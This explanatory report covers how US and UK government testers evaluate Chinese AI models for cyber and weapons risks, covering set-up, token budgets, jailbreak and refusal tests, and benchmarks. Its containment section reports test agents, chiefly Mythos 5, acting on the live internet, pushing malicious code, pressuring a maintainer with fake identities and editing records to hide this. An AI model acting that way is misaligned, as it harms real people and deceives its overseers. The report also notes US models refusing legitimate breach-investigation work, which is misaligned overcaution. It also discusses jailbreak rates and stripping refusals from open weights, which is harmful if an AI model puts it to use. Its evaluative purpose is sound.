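# How governments test rival states' AI models for influence operations, cyberattack and weapons assistance

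## What is being assessed, and who does it

Governments test generative AI models from rival states to learn what those models can do and what harm could follow. Testers obtain a model, give it tasks in areas such as computer intrusion or biology, and compare its performance with that of models from their own country. Nearly all the published work comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and nearly all of it concerns models from companies in the People's Republic of China (PRC). US officials call these "adversary" systems because of how Washington regards the developer's home country, whether or not anyone has found a fault in the model. Governments also use the same methods on their own AI systems to find out whether an adversary could subvert them.

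### Three questions that debate runs together

Asking whether a Chinese model is dangerous raises at least three questions. What could the rival state do with a model from its own industry? What could anyone do with the model once the company has published it? What does a government risk by using the model, or by running its own AI that an adversary might attack?

A rival state's agencies may have versions of a model that its developer never released. They can also remove the model's refusals and add their own specialists, data and computing power. A test of the public version therefore gives something like a lower bound on what the state could do, and it is no evidence of what the state intends.

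When the concern is misuse by anyone, a model's nationality hardly matters. A downloadable model raises the same question whether it comes from California or Beijing, which is whether it adds to what criminals or small states could already do. A developer also cannot take such a model back. UK AISI describes the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The same release can also help people who defend networks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concede this in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, while warning about a Chinese model's value to attackers. They work at Anthropic, a US company that competes with the model's developer.

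A government that relies on a foreign model may find a poor score worrying. Even a mediocre model can leak passwords to a stranger, repeat a foreign government's propaganda to its users, or contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. These risks have little to do with how well the model can break into networks.

The confusion has practical effects. When CAISI published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that American AI dominated. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes him calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and citing DeepSeek's weakness as proof. CAISI found that the models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, but it attributed the possible risk to users and national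 security to the models' poor security and censored answers. Poor performance should, if anything, reassure someone worried about what the Chinese state could do with the models. A year later, Fasano and colleagues made the opposite complaint about another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which they considered too capable to release with such weak protections. Both complaints may be right, but settling them would require different tests.

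### Basic terms

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. If the company publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough computing power can run, copy and alter it. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, did this with GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. With a closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, the company keeps the file and answers requests through its own service or a licensed host's. A model can move from one category to the other. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their findings between those dates, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

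An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. Software around the model lets it run commands, read the output and decide what to try next. In one test of Kimi K3, the agent starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called a cyber range, and has to work through a 32-step attack without human help. Agents are also vulnerable in a way that chatbots mostly are not, because they act on what they read. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page to make the agent serve the attacker instead of its user.

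Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests (a model-level safeguard), and providers can run filters or monitors around it (system-level safeguards). According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and watch the model's work. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters and monitors. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but the user can retrain the model to remove them or write a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI warns that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

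For the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed-weight US models to measure the most those models could do. This makes the comparison of the models' abilities fair, but it is a poor guide to what a member of the public could get from each, because ordinary customers of the US companies get the safeguarded versions.

A red team is a group that attacks or misuses a system, under agreed rules, to find its weaknesses. UK AISI has one that searches for "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat all of a model's safety rules. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model's score depends on how far it gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack (an "exploit").

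Governments often want to know how much a model changes what a person can do, but benchmarks measure only the model, so their scores are indirect evidence. This change, called uplift, is how much better a person or group does at a task with the model than with their best alternative, such as a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines uplift more loosely, as help beyond the user's existing knowledge. A model could meet that standard by telling a novice something that was on the first page of search results. To measure uplift in the stricter sense, a tester needs to compare two groups of people, one with the model and one without.

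### How the idea arose

The CIA was worried about Soviet progress in artificial intelligence as early as 1964, according to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026). Its analysts noted that Soviet researchers were already using a form of machine learning. They were assessing a research programme, whereas an analyst in 2025 could download DeepSeek's R1 and question the model directly.

Proposals from the first years of generative AI fall between these two. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made recommendations to US intelligence agencies in 2023. *Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Intelligence Community* is mostly about adoption. SCSP wanted the agencies to use generative AI tools at scale within two years, and to license a leading commercial model and adapt it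 with their own data rather than try to build a rival. On foreign AI, it wanted them to devote more resources to exposing influence operations that use such tools, and to warn election security and law enforcement officials earlier. This would mean studying the operations, with their fake accounts and synthetic newsreaders, rather than the models that produced the material. SCSP did want specialists with security clearance to be able to inspect and instrument models, but it meant the models the agencies themselves would use. It also expected that agencies that now track foreign leaders and institutions would eventually have to account for AI systems as semi-independent actors.

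Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology in the Biden White House, made a related case in *Spy vs. AI*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2025. She argues that AI calls for an effort like the one that produced the U-2, the spy plane the United States developed in the 1950s when it could no longer see into Soviet territory. She says the United States should be first to benefit from AI, to protect itself against enemies who use it, and to use it in keeping with democratic law and values. This article, too, focuses on what language models could do for American intelligence officers. It discusses adversaries mainly as people who will use similar tools to uncover US operations.

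In June 2025, the US government publicly gave a standards agency, rather than a spy service, the job of running adversaries' AI models in a laboratory. This work is different from studying how adversaries use AI.

### CAISI and its mandate

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order by President Biden. On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed it and shifted its focus towards competitiveness and foreign threats, which Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes as a sharp break with the earlier approach. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence",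 and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term changes little for now because the order gives it the same legal definition as the old one, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out. The centre's assessments of Chinese models up to September 2026 all appeared under the name CAISI.

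NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's duties, two of which directly concern rival states. CAISI leads evaluations of the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It also leads assessments of the security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could arise from using adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert behaviour. The second duty matches the risk a government runs by relying on a foreign model. The first covers both what a rival state could do and what anyone could do, without separating them.

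NIST names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the national security risks on which CAISI should concentrate. It mentions foreign influence only in connection with the use of adversaries' AI systems, which most naturally means a model that slants its answers to its users. Nothing in the mandate's wording plainly requires CAISI to test whether a propagandist could use such a model to produce and spread material.

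The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed CAISI to study frontier models from the PRC and publish its evaluations. That instruction is a large part of why outsiders can read these assessments. The publication policy may have narrowed since. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reported in June that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop releasing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. The article comes from a small outlet, and CAISI still published on three Chinese models in the following months. If the article is accurate, the public record now covers foreign models more than American ones for reasons unrelated to which models are riskier.

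CAISI also has an interest in the results. It is the US AI industry's main point of contact in government, and its duties include working towards American dominance of international standards. This does not make its measurements wrong, but it is a reason to check whether other evaluators agree. Sometimes they do. UK AISI and CAISI, each using its own set of tasks, both found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to that of the same US model.

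### The other agencies

NIST has few people who know how to design a nuclear weapon or run an espionage operation, so CAISI relies on other agencies for that expertise. Its mandate requires it to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the intelligence agencies to develop test methods and carry out evaluations. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so any classified work on a foreign model presumably happens inside the other agencies.

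The main forum for this cooperation, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, predates CAISI's present mandate. The AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024 and became its chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, among them Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024); the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. Members were to work together on new benchmarks, risk assessments and red-team exercises in fields ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

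TRAINS survived the change of administration. On 4 May 2026, NIST wrote that the taskforce had continued to expand under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies. Its contribution to the assessments of Chinese models is less clear. When the taskforce was founded, officials spoke of keeping adversaries from misusing American technology and did not mention testing foreign models. In 2026, its work includes examining new US models before their release. The clearest public evidence of joint work on a Chinese model is the DeepSeek evaluation, for which CAISI used private benchmarks it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

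Private companies supply some of the tests. Scale AI, a US testing and data company, has built a benchmark called DualChem under an agreement with the centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose the subject and remains responsible for interpreting the results and deciding policy.

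UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests the most advanced models from any source, often in cooperation with their developers. The department's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, describes two years of these tests in cyber security, chemistry and biology. In July 2026 UK AISI published its first public analysis of how far the leading open-weight models trail the best closed-weight ones in cyber ability. That analysis groups models by whether their weights are open, whereas CAISI groups them by whether they are from the PRC or the US. The two groupings are currently similar because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If an American company released an open-weight model of the same strength, UK AISI would group it with the other open-weight models, whose spread nobody can control,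 while CAISI would group it with the US models.

### The published assessments

| Model and developer | Published | Assessor | Domains tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 30 September 2025 | CAISI | General performance, software engineering, cyber, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, state narratives; also cost and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Late 2025 | CAISI | General capability |
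| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 2026 | CAISI | General capability |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | CAISI | General capability, cyber, safeguards on biology questions, agent hijacking, jailbreaks |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI jointly | Cyber |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 17 September 2026 | CAISI | Cyber |

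The date for GLM-5.3 comes from Fasano and colleagues. The Straits Times also reports on the assessment in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Some of the labels in the last column are broader than what the tests measured. "State narratives" in the DeepSeek evaluation refers to how often a model repeated inaccurate claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, which differs from writing propaganda on request. The biology result in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment is the number of sensitive questions that the model's safeguards blocked. It doesn't measure whether the model's answers would help someone in a laboratory.

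The assessments have become quicker, and the latest ones are narrower. CAISI reported on DeepSeek's R1 more than eight months after the model's release in January 2025, in an evaluation that used 19 benchmarks. Its findings on GLM-5.2 came out a month after that model's release. The findings on Kimi K3 came out after a week, but the testers assessed only cyber capabilities and ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

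## Obtaining a foreign model and setting up a fair test

Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, so CAISI could test the model without the company's permission. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. It then had to make technical choices, some of which can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

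### From download to working model

Anyone running a model must choose how precisely to store its weights. GLM-5.2 comes in a 16-bit version and an 8-bit version, which takes half the memory but rounds each weight more coarsely. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) says the centre chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to run that version for its customers. Coarser rounding can make a model slightly worse, so a tester trying to measure GLM-5.2's full capability might have preferred the 16-bit version.

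CAISI also used the settings Z.ai recommends, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the amount of text the model can take in at once. CAISI let the model reason for as long as its settings allow before answering.

The wording around a question also affects a model's score. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. On one set of competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and three leading US models scored between 97.1% and 100%, a rough tie that would have looked like an American lead if CAISI had left out the prompt.

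Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice, because a badly configured model still writes fluent answers. To check for them, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition for American high-school students). CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on both, which suggests that neither a configuration error nor the 8-bit format had made the model perform much worse. CAISI (2026) had checked DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same way in the spring, using only GPQA-Diamond.

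This check is useful but narrow. Both tests consist of questions with short answers, so they would expose a broken server but not a poor set-up for long tasks with tools, which make up most of the security tests. A matching score could also reflect memorized answers, since the questions may have been in the model's training data.

CAISI avoided Z.ai's own service, though using it would have been less work, and other companies that host the model. It warns that tests run on these services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A host can filter what goes in and out of a model, add hidden instructions, or replace the weights with a newer version, and it can change any of this overnight. Another laboratory can repeat a test on a downloaded file because the file stays the same.

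Using Z.ai's service would also have shown Z.ai the questions. CAISI keeps several of its benchmarks private, including one of sensitive biology questions. A developer that saw them could train its next model on them or work out what American officials worry about. British testers also avoided the developers' own services when testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

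CAISI could not run the best American models on its own servers because they are closed-weight, so it queried them through cloud services. It was therefore comparing models that the government ran itself with services that someone else ran.

### Scaffolds and token budgets

Testing a model as an agent requires a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. For most of its agent tests, CAISI used a standard scaffold from Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. This scaffold runs a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and starts again.

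Giving every model the same scaffold keeps the comparison even, but a model may do better with a scaffold designed for it. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in published software, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are its instructions to the model, scaffold and token budget.

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Evaluators limit how many an agent may use on a task, partly because tokens cost money. CAISI doesn't count all tokens equally:

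weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is everything the model writes. Unique input is text it reads for the first time. Total input also counts repeated text, which grows quickly because the scaffold normally resends the whole task history to the model at every step.

Suppose an agent writes 20,000 tokens and reads 200,000 unique tokens, and its total input, including repeats, is 3,000,000 tokens. The output counts in full, as 20,000. The unique input adds 46,000 and the total input adds 60,000, which makes 126,000 weighted tokens. That is about a quarter of the 500,000 that CAISI allowed on SWE-Bench Verified, and about an eighth of the 1 million it allowed on its set of hacking puzzles and on PortBench, where the model rewrites programs in another programming language.

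The weights resemble commercial prices. Companies usually charge most for output and very little for text that their servers have already processed. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, repeated input costs a tenth as much as new input.

UK AISI's budgets seem to count every token equally, including repeats, which may be why they look far more generous. It allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated company network and estimated that such a run with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $1.19. At the prices CAISI listed in May 2026, 100 million tokens of new input would have cost $174, so nearly all of the tokens must be repeats. The agent in the example above would have used just over 3 million tokens by this count, more than the 2.5 million UK AISI allowed for each attempt at its shorter cyber tasks.

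One critic of the Kimi K3 results, who uses such models for security research, objected that the model needs many tokens and had probably hit the 100-million-token limit while still making progress. If so, the test penalised the model for using so many tokens.

UK AISI's own research supports the general point. Token limits keep tests affordable and comparable, and UK AISI explains that they used to do little harm because older models soon got stuck however many tokens they could use. *More compute, more capability* (2026) tested leading models at a range of token budgets. About 8% of the institute's shorter cyber tasks required at least 10 million tokens, and some required as many as 50 million. On public software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Extra tokens made no difference on a healthcare benchmark, where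 every model levelled off within its usual budget. They seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In cyber and software work, a task that takes a skilled person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. With a budget of less than 30 million tokens, no model completed the simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The budget can greatly change a headline figure, such as UK AISI's estimate of the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, that estimate was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million.

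More tokens help most models, though, so the objection affects the comparison between countries only if they help Chinese models more than American ones. On the shorter tasks, there is fairly good evidence that they don't. When UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same American models as before. The published results for Kimi K3's attack on the simulated network stop at 100 million tokens, so the critic may be right about that test.

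The token budget is only one part of elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's best performance. UK AISI concedes that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models because it did not tune the tests to them. It now tests leading models at several token budgets to find where more tokens stop helping. If a model's score is low and has stopped rising, the model is probably weak in that scaffold. If the score is still rising at the limit, the tester stopped too soon, and a state with plenty of computing power could keep going.

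### When the filters are on

CAISI ran the closed-weight US models in two different configurations, depending on what it wanted to learn.

| Type of test | Closed-weight US models | Open-weight PRC models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Provider's filters off, trained refusals in place | No filters, trained refusals in place |
| Safeguards and agent security | Provider's filters on, as for the public | No filters, as for anyone who runs the model themselves |

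If testers had left OpenAI's filters on during a capability test, GPT-5.5 might have seemed worse at hacking than GLM-5.2 only because the filters blocked its attempts. A safeguard test, by contrast, measures what an ordinary user could get from the model, so the filters are part of what is being tested.

The safeguard tests therefore compare a protected American service with a Chinese model run without added protections. That is reasonable if the concern is misuse by anyone, but it is a poor way to judge how careful the companies are, because customers who use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai may encounter filters that CAISI did not test.

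The best-known safeguard result comes from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. NIST reported that, under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the test did not include any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

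Details of the set-up can't easily explain a gap that wide, but the gap was measured on models from 2025. In July 2026 CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and found it moderately robust. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The 94% figure is therefore no guide to current Chinese models, but the two results don't show how much those models have improved, because CAISI used a different set of requests in 2026.

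### What refusals leave out

In these tests, a refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down when prompted, with or without a jailbreak. People who have the weights can also alter the model so that it stops refusing, and they will choose whichever method works better. The share of requests that the model answered in the test is therefore the least that a determined user could get. If an open-weight model answers 10% of a set of dangerous questions, someone willing to alter it could get answers to at least 10%, and possibly close to 100%. CAISI calls its own safeguard results a lower bound for this reason, and UK AISI considers trained refusals often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights.

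The figure still has some value because many would-be criminals lack the skill or patience to alter a model and may look elsewhere if it refuses their requests. Refusals also matter to a company that builds a product on the model and doesn't want customers to misuse it.

Refusals in CAISI's tests provide almost no evidence of what a state could do with a model it controls, because the state can have the developer supply a version that doesn't refuse. DeepSeek's 94% result was therefore no evidence of what Beijing could do with R1-0528.

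Trained refusals can also lower a capability score, because a model that declines a task fails it. CAISI tested every model only with its refusals in place. The effect was probably small for the Chinese models, since UK AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its cyber tests of them. It could be larger in biology, where models refuse more. A tester who wanted to measure the worst case could remove the refusals and then train the model further in the dangerous subject. At least one American developer has done this with its own open-weight model to judge the risk of releasing it.

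### Versions that testers cannot get

Much of this depends on having the weights. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 with a reduced set of tests before its weights were public. NIST notes that their estimate of its overall cyber ability has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to run its standard comparison on Kimi K3 once the weights were released.

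Some Chinese developers keep their weights private. Alibaba did so with Qwen-3.7 and then announced on 19 July 2026 that Qwen-3.8 would be open, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. A foreign government can normally test a model with private weights only with any filters left on, and it reveals its test questions in the process. Anthropic and OpenAI let UK AISI test their models without filters because they treat it as a trusted partner. UK AISI would need the same cooperation from Alibaba to test Qwen-3.7 that way.

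Versions that a developer has never released are harder still to obtain. A company may have a stronger model in training, or may have adapted a published one for a military customer using data that no outsider has seen. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the behaviour and security of PRC models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The report includes an annex on Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, as well as a classified annex. Whatever dealings the company has with the military, a copy of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face is weak evidence about any version the military might run, though it suggests roughly where such a version might have started.

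### Containing the model under test

A cyber capability test gives an agent tools for attacking computers, a difficult target and as few filters as possible. UK AISI lost control of such a test in July 2026. It was running seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

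The investigators found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm.

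UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none had broken out of its test environment. UK AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary before. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the agent could not solve the task by the intended route. The faulty prompt only partly explains the behaviour, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

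Mythos 5 might have treated the whole internet as part of the exercise, so UK AISI later replayed the episode with added statements that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Anthropic also ran replays, described in Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). In replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 went on to attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A warning in the prompt is therefore weak protection, and one model's good behaviour is little evidence that the next model will behave well.

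Other testers have connected agents to the internet by accident. Anthropic found four incidents in which an outside partner told Claude during a test that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had put it online. OpenAI reported a similar error at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models.

The models in all these cases were American, and their developers could help investigate. A government that runs a downloaded Chinese model may have no such help, and it probably knows less about how the developer trained the model. So it has more reason to assume from the start that the agent may act outside its assigned task.

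UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also building finer network controls and a monitoring system that can block an agent during a test. Such controls can make a test less realistic, because human attackers use the internet freely and an agent without it may fail because it can't get a tool it needs. UK AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by restricting connections selectively. The security changes were still incomplete when UK AISI (2026) published an update on them in October 2026.

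## Testing for cyber intrusion

Someone breaking into a company's network has to find a flaw, turn it into a working attack, move from one machine to the next and avoid setting off alarms. A model may do well at one of these steps and badly at another. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measure how well a model exploits a flaw rather than how well it finds one. Government testers use short puzzles, exploit-building tasks and simulated networks, and the gap between two models can vary a lot between these kinds of test.

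### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player receives a program or a small server with a deliberate weakness and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Marking is easy because the player either has the text or doesn't. CAISI's public benchmark, CTF-Archive, uses 285 difficult challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University, and a model's score is the percentage it completes. In CAISI's July 2026 results, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, compared with 48.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 65.6% for its Mythos Preview and 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

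UK AISI has its own set of 96 short tasks, which include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), breaking weak cryptography and attacking websites. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. UK AISI uses 70 of these tasks to compare models over time. GLM-5.2 did about as well on those 70 as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty.

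Puzzles like these test many skills with few resources. But the player knows that a weakness exists and that someone has already exploited it, which a real intruder can't count on. The player also doesn't have to choose a target or keep a foothold in a network while working out what to do next. And the puzzles are becoming too easy for the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so those tasks can no longer be used to measure how much better a newer model is.

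### Building an exploit

ExploitBench tests a later stage of an attack, after someone has found the flaw. For each of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, which shows roughly where the flaw is. Real attackers also often study a newly published fix and then target people who haven't installed it.

The model then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark has 16 flags for each flaw, ordered roughly from the weakest exploit to the strongest. The model earns the lowest flags by making the faulty code run and crash. Higher flags require it to read and write the program's memory at will, and then to control which instruction the program runs next. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code they like. CAISI gives a model up to 300 messages per flaw and reports the percentage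 of all available flags that it captures.

Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint British and American test, but NIST reports that it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable US models did so on an average of 20. All of Kimi K3's points came from steps short of full code execution, so the score is not the share of flaws it successfully attacked. Partial exploits matter because a person or a stronger model could complete them, but an attacker who stops at a crash has usually caused only a nuisance.

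Even a model with a full score would usually need to exploit a second flaw to take over someone's computer, because Chrome runs V8 inside a restricted process. The benchmark also covers only one piece of software, so a model trained on browser engines could score well but be of little use against other targets, such as a company's email server.

CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published six days later, gives it 24%. Neither explains the difference. If all 16 flags are available for every flaw, there are 656 in total, and the gap is about 17 flags. CAISI's margin of error is 0.9 points, so chance could account for the gap, though only just.

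A change in the set-up seems at least as likely. For the earlier report, CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in its own testing software and switched on an option called AutoNudge. The joint assessment doesn't give these details. Another set-up can produce the higher figure, since Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.2 is 24.4%, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Testers can also raise a score by counting every flag that a model captures in any of several attempts, instead of averaging the attempts. For a comparison with Kimi K3, 24% is the better figure because the joint assessment reports the two models side by side, and it puts Kimi K3 ahead by 8 points rather than nearly 11.

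A larger discrepancy appeared in the autumn, when OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. MindFort, a security vendor, describes OpenAI's test as 20 serious V8 flaws on which the model has to achieve full code execution, so the score doesn't mean that the model captured every flag in CAISI's version. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Three quite different tests therefore share a name, and OpenAI's 100% and Kimi K3's 32% come from two of them.

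### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is the closest of the three to a real intrusion. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where the agent has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers run each model ten times and record the average number of steps it completes and how often it completes all 32.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have ended at around step 15 on average. Four US models had already completed the attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. An attacker may care more about a single success than about the average, because a failed attempt does the attacker little harm if nobody notices it. UK AISI estimated that a run using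 the full 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model in the comparison and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled. The record of steps doesn't show why it stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the technical skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The cause matters for forecasting misuse because a person could help a model that loses track, and better software around the model might too, but neither would easily make up for missing technical skill.

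The steps also vary in difficulty, so a model at step 22 is not twice as capable as one at step 11. UK AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence for comparing models than its short tasks, because it has few ranges and many tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the range The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. Sustained work on a network seems to need skills that the short tasks don't measure well.

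### What the models refuse

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to help as well as its ability. It wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, on subjects such as sabotage and getting past common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective public jailbreak. When CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks to carry out as an agent, the model never refused to continue.

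The wording of the tasks probably explains this. Nothing in an exploit-building task indicates a crime, and security researchers also build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. A model trained to refuse all such work would refuse to help defenders too. When Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its own systems, for example, the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

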